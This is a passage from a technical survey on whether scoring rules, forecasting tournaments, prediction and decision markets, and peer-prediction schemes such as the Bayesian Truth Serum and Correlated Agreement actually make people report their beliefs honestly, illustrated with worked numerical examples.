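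Frongillo and colleagues, who call I-ELF ELF, prove that with n entrants the number of events it needs grows in proportion to n log n, compared with log n for an ordinary contest in which everyone is honest. Suppose an organiser with 100 entrants wants to be 95% sure of picking someone whose mean squared distance from the true probabilities is within 0.1 of the best entrant's. Their formulas guarantee this with about 1,500 events for the ordinary contest and about 444,000 for I-ELF. Both figures are upper bounds, so fewer events might be enough.

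A contest needs fewer events if reports only have to be approximately truthful. Frongillo and colleagues adapt a machine-learning method, Follow the Regularized Leader, so that a forecaster's chance of winning rises smoothly with their total score instead of jumping from 0 to 1. For any report further than a set distance from the forecaster's belief, some other report then gives a better chance of winning, whatever the rivals do. The number of events needed to pick a near-best forecaster grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasters.

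Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, know of no significant competition that has used either I-ELF or the smoothed version, and they think the reliance on chance is an important reason. They propose scoring entrants against the average forecast of the most accurate other entrants instead of against the outcomes. If an event with a true probability of 0.05 happens, a forecast of 0.06 might then be scored against an estimate of 0.04 instead of against 1.

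The paper's proof that honest reporting is an equilibrium covers only an idealised contest, in which the organiser scores entrants against the true probabilities and everyone's errors follow a suitable symmetric pattern. The paper doesn't prove this for the scheme that estimates the probabilities from other entrants' reports. In data from 1,683 people who each answered 50 questions, the new scores predicted accuracy on other questions better than Brier scores did, but those people were not competing under the new rule.

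### Do more questions make contestants honest?

Many organisers are partly right to assume that strategy matters less in a long contest because luck evens out. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) simulated a perfect predictor in a five-question tournament with 30 other players. The predictor finished in the top three 13.5% of the time with honest forecasts, and 17.3% of the time when it distorted two of them. The gain from distorting a single forecast became much smaller once the tournament had more than about ten questions.

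*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) proves that long contests need not be even approximately truthful. A weak forecaster gains by exaggerating, which makes their total score more variable, but a strong one can gain by doing the opposite to protect a lead.

Suppose 25 independent events each have a probability of either 0.3 or 0.7, and an expert knows which. The only rival reports 0.5 every time. If the expert reports honestly, the two tie when 10 events go the less likely way, and the rival wins when more do, so the expert wins 86% of the time. If the expert reports 0.4 and 0.6 instead, the expert still wins when 11 events go the less likely way, and so wins 96% of the time.

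With 100 events, the same misreport raises the chance of winning from about 98% to 99.9%. An expert who wants only to win will misreport even for this small gain, and the organiser will receive 100 distorted forecasts. Monroe and colleagues prove that, with enough events, an expert facing nearly honest entrants does better by hedging this way than by submitting any nearly honest reports. That setting therefore has no nearly honest equilibrium.

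They also prove that in a contest between two forecasters, both will report close to their beliefs if each is unsure enough about the other's reports and neither expects to be far ahead. The last condition tends to fail in a long contest, because it separates good forecasters from bad ones.

Contestants can also change strategy if they see the standings before making their last forecasts. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) therefore recommends collecting all forecasts in advance, as well as avoiding winner-takes-all prizes.

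### How forecasting platforms score and pay

Metaculus keeps its time-averaged scores proper by counting the days after an early resolution as zeros. In 2021, Good Judgment Open, a forecasting site that awards top performers the title of "superforecaster", instead averaged the Brier score only over the days until a question resolved. Sempere and Lawsen prove that this made the score improper.

In their example, a question has a 10% chance of resolving Yes after two weeks, and otherwise resolves No after a year. The forecaster reports p for two weeks and then 0. The first report carries full weight if the answer is Yes but only 2/52 of the weight if it is No, so the expected penalty is

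0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p².

This is lowest when p is about 0.74, more than seven times the honest probability. Sempere and Lawsen also give a more extreme case, a two-year question that has a 1% chance of resolving Yes on the first day and otherwise resolves No. They calculate a best report of 99.86%, but they entered 1 instead of 0.01 in their formula. The correct figure is about 88%, which still supports their conclusion that the distortion can be very large.

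They found some Good Judgment Open forecasts that started suspiciously high, including one on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office. They don't believe forecasters did this deliberately, and one question isn't enough to separate the effect of the score from ordinary error.

Impatience can produce the same bias even under a proper score. A leading forecaster on another site, CSET-Foretell, explained a high forecast by noting that a Yes would bring points soon, while a No would take years, and added, "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then". *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) shows that discounting later rewards makes a proper score improper. If a forecaster believes 0.3 and values points from a No half as much as points from a Yes, the best report under the Brier score is about 0.46.

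A developer at Cultivate Labs, which builds Good Judgment Open's software, worried that prizes for top places created "perverse incentives", in a comment on an earlier version of the critique posted by Sempere and Lawsen. The company had tried awarding prizes by lottery and found it somewhat helpful. David Manheim added that a tournament encourages risk-taking if a good result brings prestige and a bad one carries no penalty.

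Metaculus has changed its prize rules several times. In April 2021, it introduced a rule based on Kelly betting, a formula for sizing bets. It later found that a bot copying the community's forecast would have come first in one tournament and won about 15% of the prize money. In November 2021, it began hiding the community forecast for the first part of each question. Copying the crowd can be honest, since the copier may believe the crowd is right, but the organiser learns nothing from it.

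The next problem was that one person sometimes won over 90% of the money, as Sylvain explained when announcing a new rule in *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* (2024). Each forecaster now receives a Peer score on every question, which is 100 times the difference between their log score and the average of the other forecasters' log scores. The site adds up each forecaster's Peer scores and divides the prize money in proportion to the squares of the totals. Forecasters with negative totals receive nothing.

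Dividing the money in proportion to the totals themselves would have been closer to a proper score, but Metaculus rejected this because it spread the money too thinly. Sylvain's *New Tournament Scoring* lists five criteria for the choice, including simplicity and the share going to top forecasters, but not properness. When applied to past tournaments, the new rule cut the winner's average share from 41% to 21% and raised the top ten's from 61% to 73%.

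To estimate the size of the distortion, suppose a forecaster believes 0.7 on one question while everyone else reports 0.5. The table shows the report that maximizes the forecaster's expected squared total, assuming the other questions are independent and the forecaster's total stays positive.

| Points expected from other questions | Best report | Gain in expected prize over honesty |
|---|---|---|
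| 1,200 | 0.72 | About 0.01% |
| 300 | 0.79 | About 0.8% |

In Sylvain's example of a $1,000 tournament, forecasters with 1,200 and 300 points earn $762 and $48. Misreporting would gain them roughly 7 cents and 40 cents, respectively, if it did not change the overall sum of squares. This supports Metaculus's claim that its rule is effectively proper for leading forecasters, as far as money is concerned. But the forecaster with 300 points would move a forecast by nine percentage points to gain 40 cents, so a small incentive does not guarantee a small distortion. Longer tournaments reduce both the gain and the distortion. Metaculus's seasonal $50,000 contest for AI forecasters has 300 to 500 questions.

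### Markets that pay for improvements

A market scoring rule pays each trader for the change their trade makes to the score of the public probability, so it doesn't need to rank traders. Suppose the public probability is 0.5 and a trader who believes 0.7 moves it there. With the Brier score as a reward, the trader gains 0.16 if the event happens and loses 0.24 if it doesn't, for an expected profit of 0.04. Any other single trade has a lower expected profit.

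The intermediate scores cancel in the sum of all payments, so the organiser's total cost is the score of the final probability minus the score of the opening probability. This difference is at most 0.25 if the market opens at 0.5.

Someone who trades more than once also has to consider what other traders will learn. Suppose Alice and Bob each privately see a different fair coin flip, and the event happens only if both land heads. The market opens at 0.25. Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again.

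If Alice reports honestly in her first trade, she moves the probability to 0.5 after heads or to 0 after tails, for an expected profit of 0.0625. Bob infers her coin's result from the move, combines it with his own and sets the probability to 1 or 0. He earns 0.125 on average, and Alice can earn nothing from her second trade.

If Alice instead leaves the probability at 0.25, Bob can use only the result of his own coin. He earns 0.0625, and his move reveals that result to Alice. She then makes the final correction and earns 0.125, twice what she would earn without waiting.

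Bluffing can earn Alice even more if Bob trusts her. Suppose she sees tails, so she knows the event can't happen, but she raises the probability to 0.5 as if she had seen heads. She loses 0.1875 points on this move. If Bob has heads, he moves the probability to 1, and Alice earns 1 point by moving it to 0. If Bob has tails, he moves it to 0, and she earns nothing more. Her expected profit is 0.5 − 0.1875 = 0.3125. If Bob expected this, he would stop trusting her first move, so she could not rely on the bluff.

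Traders gain by waiting in this example because the coins are complements, meaning each is worth more to someone who already knows the other. If Alice and Bob had seen the same coin, their information would be substitutes, and whoever traded first would earn everything. Chen and Waggoner prove that under a strict form of substitutability, traders reveal their information immediately in every equilibrium, while under the corresponding form of complementarity they delay as long as possible. If the information does not meet the condition for substitutes, there is some order of trading for which no equilibrium has all traders reveal their information immediately.

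Chen and Waggoner report largely negative results on designing a score that turns any information into substitutes, although they suggest ways to encourage substitutability in practice. Delay is less serious than permanent misreporting, since the final probability in the example is correct either way, but it matters if somebody has to act on the market's probability before trading ends.

Many markets use play money and reward the traders with the highest balances, which brings back the incentives of a contest. Witkowski and colleagues note that the organiser can avoid this by drawing one winner at random, with each trader's chance of winning proportional to their balance, as long as no money leaves the system.

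### Choosing the option with the best forecast

The forecasts discussed so far do not affect the events they predict. They would in decision markets, which Robin Hanson and others have proposed. A firm opens a market on the success of each option it is considering, chooses the option with the highest forecast and cancels all trades on the others. Oesterheld and Conitzer write in *Decision Scoring Rules* that Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm were the first to point out, in 2010, that this creates bad incentives.

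Suppose the last trader in such a market has the following beliefs about options A and B.

| Option | Current forecast | Trader's belief | Expected profit from correcting it, if chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.16 |

If the trader corrects both forecasts, the firm chooses A, and the trader's expected profit is 0.01. The trader does better by correcting the forecast for B and lowering the one for A to 0.6. The firm then chooses B, which raises the trader's expected profit to 0.16. The firm also cancels the trade on A, so the false forecast doesn't reduce the trader's profit. The firm ends up with the worse option, even though the Brier score is proper and the forecast for the chosen option is honest.

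Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a fix found by Yiling Chen and colleagues, in which the firm gives every option some chance of being chosen and divides the trader's score by the chosen option's chance. Suppose the firm chooses the option with the highest forecast 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time. The option with a 1% chance then pays 100 times as much if chosen, so the trader's expected profit from each forecast is the same as if the firm were certain to test that option. The trader earns 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17 in total by correcting both forecasts honestly, but only 0.13 by moving A to 0.6.

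The firm has to commit to choosing, 1% of the time, an option it believes is worse, which may be unacceptable for a merger or a medical treatment. The payments also become very large. A trader who moves the forecast for B from 0.3 to 0.7 normally gains or loses 0.4, but if the firm chooses B with a chance of 1%, the trader gains or loses 40. Lowering that chance makes the payments even larger.

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an expert who recommends an option and predicts its outcome, when the firm always follows the recommendation. Paying for accuracy alone fails, because the expert will recommend whichever option is easiest to predict. For example, the best option might lead to four equally likely outcomes, while a bad one leads to a single certain outcome. Under the version of the Brier score they use, an honest prediction then earns an expected reward of 0.25 for the best option and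 1 for the bad one.

They prove that, aside from extreme cases, a proper scheme can give the expert a strict incentive to be honest only about which option is best and its expected utility, not about its risk. When an option can only succeed or fail, this is no limitation, because the expected utility determines the probability of success.

One scheme that works pays the expert m × y − m²/2, where m is the expected utility the expert reports and y is the utility the firm obtains. An expert who believes the expected utility is μ expects to be paid m × μ − m²/2, which reaches its maximum of μ²/2 when m = μ. For positive utilities, a better option therefore always pays more in expectation. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, recommending option A honestly earns 0.32 on average, compared with 0.245 for B.

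This is equivalent to selling the expert shares in the project at a rising price. The expert buys until the price reaches what a share is worth, which reveals that value and gives the expert a stake in the project's success. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, except in degenerate cases, every proper scheme has this form, so no expert may profit from failure. This rules out short-selling. In their general model of several experts, the firm also can't pay experts according to how much their reports change its mind, as a prediction market would. A strictly proper scheme must therefore pay even some experts who turn out to contribute nothing.

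### Self-fulfilling forecasts

A forecast can also change an event's probability without anyone choosing among options. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if a well-known forecaster says 10%, because depositors stay calm. If the forecaster says 95%, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the chance of failure becomes 95%. Both forecasts are accurate once published, but the expected Brier penalty is 0.09 for the first and 0.0475 for the second, so a forecaster who cares only about the score will say 95% and cause the run.

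The score can even favour a forecast that is inaccurate once published. If a report of p makes the probability of failure 0.1 + 0.8p, the only accurate report is 0.5. Its expected penalty is 0.25, the highest of any report, while reports of 0 and 1 each have an expected penalty of only 0.1. The proof that the Brier score is proper does not apply here, because it assumes that the report does not affect the probability.

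Asking for a separate forecast for each possible action makes the influence explicit, but brings back the problem of decision markets. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives an example in which someone picks whichever of two actions a forecaster rates more likely to succeed. The forecaster maximizes the Brier score by reporting 0.2 for the better action and 0.25 for the worse one. The person then takes the worse action, whose forecast is accurate. The forecast for the better action is false, but nobody can check it because that action is never tried.

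The paper's remedy is to pay the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the person who acts. The forecaster then wants to bring about the best action, but all forecasts that lead to it earn the same, even inaccurate ones. Adding a small multiple of the Brier score, less than a quarter in this example, makes the accurate forecast for the chosen action strictly best without changing which action the forecaster prefers. The forecast for the other action still can't be scored, because that action isn't taken.

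## Is honesty best when answers are scored against other people's answers?

A proper score needs an outcome, and for many questions the designer can't observe one. Nobody can look up whether an essay deserved a B, and only the patient knows whether a new drug caused a headache. The designer can instead score each answer by comparing it with other people's answers. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 schemes of this kind and finds that the evidence that they work on people is limited and generally weak. Many of the schemes come with a proof that honesty is an equilibrium, but some of these proofs hold only for very large groups, and many don't rule out that respondents may earn more if they are all dishonest.

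### Paying for agreement

The simplest scheme rewards two people if their answers match. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used it in a 2004 computer game in which two players labelled the same picture and scored when their labels agreed. Suppose one player recognises the animal in a picture as an Iberian lynx, but thinks there is a 20% chance that the other will write "Iberian lynx" and a 70% chance of "lynx". If a match earns one point, the expected reward is 0.2 points for the more precise label and 0.7 for the common one. The player therefore maximises the expected score by withholding the more precise label. Lehmann, who also uses a lynx as an example, calls these games "disguised guessing games".

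As with the two diners, honesty is still an equilibrium if everyone thinks the other person's most likely answer is the same as their own. *Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) gives the example of people counting the customers in the same restaurant at the same time.

Their own scheme, the Peer Truth Serum, instead requires that observing an answer raise its probability by a larger factor than any other answer's. The scheme awards points for a match in inverse proportion to how common the answer is among earlier reports. If "Iberian lynx" is ten times rarer than "lynx", a match on it earns ten points instead of one. The player then expects 2 points from honestly answering "Iberian lynx" and 0.7 from answering "lynx".

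The theorem is true as long as the published frequencies are close to what players believed before they saw the picture. But players could label every picture "Iberian lynx" and collect ten points each time, at least until the published frequencies reflected those labels. Economists call an equilibrium uninformative if people's reports do not depend on what they observed.

### Peer prediction

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) introduced peer prediction, a way to use proper scores when there is no outcome to check answers against. The method treats each answer as a forecast of someone else's answer.

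Suppose a hotel is well run with probability 0.7 and badly run otherwise. If it is well run, 80% of guests like their stay, compared with 10% if it is badly run. These figures come from *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014). The designer and the guests all know these probabilities, but nobody knows which kind of hotel it is. The method has three steps.

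1. The designer calculates what each guest should expect from another guest. Someone who liked the stay should think it 76.4% likely that another guest did too. Someone who disliked it should put this probability at 33.9%.
2. Each guest reports "liked" or "disliked", and the scheme converts the report into the corresponding probability.
3. The scheme applies a proper score to that probability, using another guest's report as the outcome.

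The table shows the payments when the score is one minus the Brier penalty.

| Guest's report | Other guest reports "liked" | Other guest reports "disliked" |
|---|---|---|
| "Liked", converted to 0.764 | 0.944 | 0.416 |
| "Disliked", converted to 0.339 | 0.563 | 0.885 |

If the others are honest, a guest who liked the stay expects a score of 0.820 from an honest report and 0.639 from a false one. For a guest who disliked it, the figures are 0.776 and 0.595. A false report in effect submits a probability the guest doesn't believe, and a proper score penalizes that. Peer prediction also works at the famous restaurant described earlier, where an unhappy diner expects 0.79 from honesty and 0.75 from lying.

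However, the hotel guests could earn more by all giving the same answer regardless of their stay. Each receives 0.944 if they all report "liked" and 0.885 if they all report "disliked", compared with an average of 0.802 if they all report honestly. Both fixed answers are equilibria, because a guest who deviated alone would receive less.

Changing the payments can't always remove this problem. According to *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings proved in 2005 that in every scheme that asks two people one yes-or-no question and nothing else, and has a truthful equilibrium, some uninformative equilibrium pays more than the truthful one.

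A scheme that uses reports from more people can do more to favor honesty. The score chosen in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* makes honesty pay more than any other equilibrium in which reports depend on observations. Making honesty also pay more than equilibria in which people give fixed answers, whatever they observe, requires a further change to the payments. The designer must still know the prior, meaning the probabilities that everyone holds before observing anything.

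A designer who doesn't know the prior could estimate the probabilities from reports on many similar questions. Kamble, Marn and colleagues (2018) show in *A Truth Serum for Large-Scale Evaluations* that this can make fixed answers even more attractive. They use the spherical score, which divides the probability given to what happened by the square root of the sum of the squares of all the stated probabilities.

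Suppose there are m equally likely answers and two people's answers are unrelated. If everyone is honest, the designer estimates a probability of 1/m for each answer, so each person earns

(1/m) / √(m × (1/m)²) = 1/√m.

If everyone always gives the same answer, the designer estimates that its probability is 1, and each person earns 1. With 100 possible answers, honest reporting earns each person 0.1. Both strategies would have paid 1/√m if the designer had kept the original probabilities, so the whole gap comes from estimating the probabilities from the reports.

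Unrelated answers are an extreme case, since one person's observation gives no information about another's. But the problem remains when the answers are related. Suppose there are four equally common answers, and a peer agrees with probability 0.7 and gives each of the other answers with probability 0.1. Honest answers then score √(0.7² + 3 × 0.1²) = 0.72, while a fixed answer still scores 1.

The theorem behind peer prediction is true, but it shows only that honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium. Respondents have a reason to be honest if they expect others to be honest, but the theorem gives them no reason to expect that. The abstract by Miller and colleagues mentions the equilibrium, but it also describes a system that "induces honest reporting of feedback", which the proof does not support.

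### The Bayesian Truth Serum

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) removed the need for the designer to know the prior. Respondents answer the question and predict how many people will give each answer. The scheme rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

For a large survey, let xⱼ be the share of people who give answer j, and let yⱼ be the share that a particular respondent predicts. Let Yⱼ be the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for j, an average calculated by multiplying instead of adding. A respondent who gives answer k receives

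ln(xₖ / Yₖ) + the sum over all answers j of xⱼ × ln(yⱼ / xⱼ).

The first part is the information score, which is positive if answer k is more common than predicted. The second part is a log score for the respondent's predictions, adjusted so that a perfect prediction earns zero.

Suppose thousands of people stay at the hotel in the earlier example. Honest guests who liked their stay predict that 76.4% of the others did, and honest guests who disliked it predict 33.9%. The table gives the resulting information scores.

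| | Well-run hotel | Badly run hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share of "liked" | 80% | 10% |
| Average prediction for "liked" | 65% | 37% |
| Information score for "liked" | 0.21 | −1.30 |
| Actual share of "disliked" | 20% | 90% |
| Average prediction for "disliked" | 29% | 60% |
| Information score for "disliked" | −0.37 | 0.41 |

A guest who liked the stay is about 95% sure that the hotel is well run, and so expects an information score of 0.13 from honesty and −0.33 from lying. A guest who disliked it thinks there is a 34% chance that the hotel is well run, and expects 0.14 from honesty and −0.79 from lying. Witkowski and Parkes give 0.191 and −0.243 for the first guest because they treat the share of satisfied guests as certain to be 76.4%. The share is actually either 80% or 10%, and 76.4% is the average of the two, weighted by the guest's beliefs. Honesty still has the higher expected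 score when the correct figures are used.

Prelec emphasises that honesty is best even for people who think they are in a minority. At the famous restaurant, an unhappy diner expects only 30% of people to be unhappy. But happy diners expect 10% to be unhappy, so the unhappy diner expects "bad" to be more common than people predict on average.

Fixed answers are less of a problem here than in peer prediction, but the formula does not make honesty more profitable for the group as a whole. The two parts of the score cancel exactly when averaged over all respondents, whatever people report. An honest group therefore averages zero, as does a group in which everyone writes "liked" and predicts that everyone else will too. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* notes that Prelec's guarantee about other equilibria concerns only the information score,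 and that other equilibria may tie with honesty. A designer can give the prediction score less weight so that the hotel guests earn more from honesty than from a fixed answer.

### A counterexample with three respondents

Prelec's theorem applies as the number of respondents approaches infinity. Witkowski and Parkes show that it can fail badly in a small group. In their example, the same hotel has three guests. One of them liked the stay and assumes that the other two will be honest.

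With so few people, the actual share of an answer could be zero, which would make the logarithm infinite. The small-group version of the scheme prevents this by adding one imaginary answer of each kind. It also leaves out the guest being scored and one other guest, and repeats the calculation for each choice of the other guest. With three guests, each calculation therefore uses just one guest's report plus the two imaginary answers.

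| Remaining guest | "Liked": share against prediction | "Disliked": share against prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Liked the stay | 66.7% against 76.4% | 33.3% against 23.6% |
| Disliked the stay | 33.3% against 33.9% | 66.7% against 66.1% |

In both cases "liked" is less common than predicted and "disliked" is more common, so the guest does better by writing "disliked", whatever the remaining guest thinks. Witkowski and Parkes add the prediction scores and both calculations and find that the guest can expect to earn −0.450 by being honest and 0.298 by lying. An honest guest would do better by refusing to take part.

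For this hotel, an honest answer becomes the better choice once there are six guests. But the imaginary answers also distort the predictions. With n guests, a guest who liked the stay does best by predicting (0.764 × (n − 2) + 1) / n, which is 0.588 for three guests and 0.759 for 100. The best prediction gets closer to the honest one, 0.764, as the group grows, but never reaches it in a finite group.

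The number of respondents needed depends on the prior, which the designer doesn't know. Witkowski and Parkes name two papers that discuss the method without mentioning this limitation. The original theorem holds only as the number of respondents grows without bound, so it doesn't guarantee that honesty is optimal for a panel of three or four experts, though some people apply it to panels that small.

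### Repairing it for small groups

Witkowski and Parkes offer a replacement, the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, for yes-or-no questions and groups of three or more. Each guest gives the same two reports. To score the first guest's answer, the scheme takes the second guest's prediction and moves it up if the first guest wrote "liked" or down if they wrote "disliked", by the distance from the prediction to 0 or 1, whichever is closer. The scheme then scores the result as a forecast of the third guest's answer, using one minus the Brier penalty. It scores the first guest's own prediction in the same way and adds the two scores.

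Suppose the first guest liked the stay and the second did not, so the second predicts 0.339. An honest answer from the first guest moves this forecast to 0.678, and a lie moves it to 0. Someone who knew both guests' opinions would predict 0.664, which is much closer to 0.678. If the second guest also liked the stay, an honest answer moves the forecast to 1 and a lie moves it to 0.528. Someone who knew both opinions would then predict 0.795, which is closer to 1. On average across both cases, an honest answer earns 0.79 and a lie earns 0.664.

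The method works because the two possible forecasts are equally far from the second guest's prediction. Learning that the first guest liked the stay always raises the probability that the third did, so the higher forecast is closer to the correct belief. Under the Brier score, the closer of two forecasts has the better expected score.

This theorem holds exactly for every group of at least three, and payments are never negative. But it proves only that honesty is an equilibrium. If all the guests write "liked" and predict that 100% of the others will too, each receives the maximum score of 2, while an honest guest who liked the stay expects about 1.61. Nobody can gain by leaving this uninformative equilibrium, so the fix for small groups reintroduces the weakness of peer prediction.

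### Using several questions

Fixed answers can be detected because people who always write "liked" agree about different hotels as well as about the same one. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh used this in a 2013 scheme, which *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* describes and extends.

Suppose two guests each review several hotels of the kind described above. The scheme picks one hotel that both have reviewed and pays each guest a dollar if their reports on it match. It then compares the first guest's report on a second hotel with the second guest's report on a third, and takes a dollar back from each guest if those match. The guests must not know which hotels the scheme will use for the payment and which for the deduction.

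Honest guests agree about the same hotel 72.2% of the time and about different hotels 51.6% of the time, so each earns an average of 20.6 cents. If both always write "liked", both rates are 100% and they earn nothing. Even if only one of them always gives the same answer, the two rates are equal and the average payment is zero.

Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that when there are two possible answers and people's honest answers are positively correlated, honesty earns a higher reward than any other combination of strategies, except for a tie when both people always swap the two answers. The theorem is correct, and they described extending it to more than two answers as an important open problem.

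*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* shows the problem with paying for exact matches when there are three or more possible answers. Suppose two people grade essays as weak, fair or strong, and each pair of grades has the following probability.

| First grader | Second: weak | Second: fair | Second: strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Fair | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
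| Strong | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.34 |

Honest graders agree about the same essay 64% of the time and about different essays 34% of the time, for an average payment of 0.30. Suppose both instead write "weak" whenever they think an essay is weak or fair. They then agree about the same essay 88% of the time and about different essays 52% of the time, so the average payment rises to 0.36. Honesty is still an equilibrium here, but it doesn't pay the most.

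Merging the two grades is profitable because when one grader thinks an essay is weak, the other is more likely than usual to think it is fair. The paper proves that the extension keeps its full guarantee if each observation makes every different answer from another person less likely. When any two people's observations follow the same pattern, as they do here, the guarantee fails without this condition. The condition is plausible for a question such as whether an animal swims, flies or walks, but not for a scale of grades.

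The researchers checked 325,523 assessments that students in 17 online courses gave one another, covering 104 questions. The condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with four or five. The researchers had to assume that the reported grades roughly matched what students really thought.

### Correlated Agreement

The paper's remedy, Correlated Agreement, counts two answers as a match if they occur together more often on the same question than on different questions. In the essay example, "weak" and "fair" occur together in a given order 12% of the time for the same essay and 9% of the time for different essays, so they count as a match, but "weak" and "strong" do not.

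Honest graders now earn 0.36 and would gain nothing by merging the two lower grades. For each pair of observations, the proof subtracts the pair's probability on different questions from its probability on the same question. The average payment is the sum of these differences over the pairs that count as matches. With honest reports, the sum includes every positive difference and no negative one, so no other strategy can make it larger.

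The guarantee is weaker than the one for two answers, because strategies other than a fixed answer may tie with honesty. In the essay example, "weak" and "fair" match the same grades, so the scheme gives graders no reason to distinguish between them. This problem doesn't arise on a five-point scale where each grade matches only itself and its neighbours, because every grade then matches a different set of grades. The researchers found no two answers with the same matches in about half of the 104 questions.

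The designer doesn't need the full table of probabilities, but must know which pairs of answers are positively correlated. If the designer wrongly assumed that "weak" and "fair" were not positively correlated, the scheme would pay only for exact matches, and graders could again gain by merging the two answers.

When the designer doesn't know the correlations, the scheme can estimate them from the reports. It divides the questions into two halves and uses the estimates from each half to score the other. Respondents have little to gain by distorting the estimates, because the correct list of matches also allows the highest average payment. This version is only approximately truthful. Each person must answer a number of questions proportional to n³/ε², where n is the number of possible answers and ε is the permitted gain from misreporting. With five grades and an ε of 0.05, n³/ε² is 50,000,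 which must be multiplied by a constant not given in the theorem.

*Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* later proved a stronger approximate guarantee that honesty earns a higher reward than any strategy except a relabelling, up to a small error. It also covers answers on a continuous scale, such as commuting times. The method estimates how informative one person's reports are about another's. On average, this estimate is never too high, so people can't increase their reward by distorting it.

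### People who answer only one question

Correlated Agreement requires each person to answer at least two questions, which many reviewers never do. Kamble and colleagues designed a scheme that needs many questions in total but only one answer from each person. It pays a person when their answer matches another person's, and the payment is inversely proportional to the square root of how often two people agree on that answer across the other questions.

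Suppose many restaurants resemble the famous one. Two honest diners both write "good" 78.75% of the time and both write "bad" 3.75% of the time, so a match on "good" pays $1.13 and a match on "bad" pays $5.16. An unhappy diner expects $1.55 from honesty and $0.79 from lying, while a happy diner expects $1.01 and $0.52.

If everyone is honest, the average payment is $1.08. If everyone always writes "bad", the frequency of agreement rises to 100% and the payment falls to $1. Kamble and colleagues prove that, as the number of questions grows, honesty pays at least as much as any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy.

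Because the theorem is restricted to a shared strategy, it does not protect the designer from a small group that coordinates on one question. If the reviewers of one restaurant all write "bad" while everyone else is honest, "bad" remains rare overall and they each collect $5.16. Kamble and colleagues point out this equilibrium themselves. Their theorem also holds only for large numbers of questions.

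### Agreeing about the wrong thing

Respondents can also earn more than they would by answering honestly if they base their answers on something easier to observe. Suppose half of the essays are long and half are short, and both graders, without reading them, write "strong" for long essays and "weak" for short ones. They always agree about the same essay and agree about different essays half of the time. Correlated Agreement pays them 0.50 on average, compared with 0.36 for honest grading.

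The theorem still holds, because it assumes that a report depends only on the grader's opinion of the essay. But a proof that covers every strategy within a model may leave out strategies that are easy to use in practice. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* cites a proposal to check a random sample of answers against the truth instead. That takes some expert effort, but a grader who expects a check has a reason to read the essay even if the other grader doesn't read it.

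### What more questions cannot achieve

A designer can't always identify honest answers by collecting more data. In *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction*, Zheng, Yu and Chen (2021) prove a limit that applies to any payment rule if respondents use the same strategy on every question.

Suppose "liked" and "disliked" are equally common, and a designer thinks a particular reviewer may either share other people's tastes and agree with them 80% of the time, or have opposite tastes and agree with them 20% of the time. A reviewer with ordinary tastes who swaps every answer produces exactly the same data as an honest reviewer with opposite tastes. A payment rule that pays strictly more for honesty than for swapping in the first case must therefore do the reverse in the second, so no rule can make honesty the only best choice in both.

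The same argument applies whenever the designer considers two sets of probabilities possible and relabelling one person's answers turns one set into the other. The designer must therefore rule out such pairs in advance, for example by assuming that people who like the same thing tend to agree. Correlated Agreement does this by requiring the designer to know the sign of the correlation between each pair of answers.

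Zheng and colleagues also give an exact condition for strict truthfulness in schemes that pay for each question separately, as most do. For any given report, the expected payment is linear in the respondent's belief about other people's answers. Beliefs that call for different reports must therefore lie in separate regions with straight boundaries. As with the variance earlier, mixtures can make this impossible. If a mixture of beliefs that call for "liked" is identical to a mixture of beliefs that call for "disliked", no such scheme can separate them. The boundaries may depend on how common each answer is across the other questions, but only in ways that the payment formula can reproduce.

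A designer who never learns the true answer is also more limited in what they can ask for. If engineers eventually learn what a bridge cost, scoring by squared error can elicit an expert's expected cost without asking for anything else. Zheng and colleagues consider two experts whose information is independent once the true answer is fixed, and a designer who is unsure how accurate each expert is. In this setting, a scheme that pays separately for each question can elicit a full set of probabilities in some cases, but it can't elicit the expected cost alone if there are three or more possible costs.

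## Do people report honestly under schemes that are truthful on paper?

Most of the proofs so far assume that respondents want the highest expected score. If respondents are paid in dollars, the tenth dollar must be worth as much to them as the first, which is not true for a risk-averse person. A designer can adjust the payments for risk aversion, but respondents may still misunderstand or ignore the new rule.

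### Why risk-averse people report closer to 0.5

Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has probability p and reports r. The payment is 1 − (1 − r)² dollars if it rains and 1 − r² dollars if it stays dry. This is the Brier score turned into a reward, which economists call the quadratic scoring rule. Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker (2011), in *Comonotonic Proper Scoring Rules to Measure Ambiguity and Subjective Beliefs*, find the report with the highest expected payment by setting the derivative to zero:

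2p(1 − r) − 2(1 − p)r = 0, so r = p.

Now suppose that the forecaster cares about the usefulness of the money, U, instead of the amount. Raising r still adds to the payment for rain and reduces the payment for dry weather, but each change now counts in proportion to U′, the value of an extra dollar at that level of payment. The condition becomes

r / (1 − r) = p / (1 − p) × U′(payment if it rains) / U′(payment if dry).

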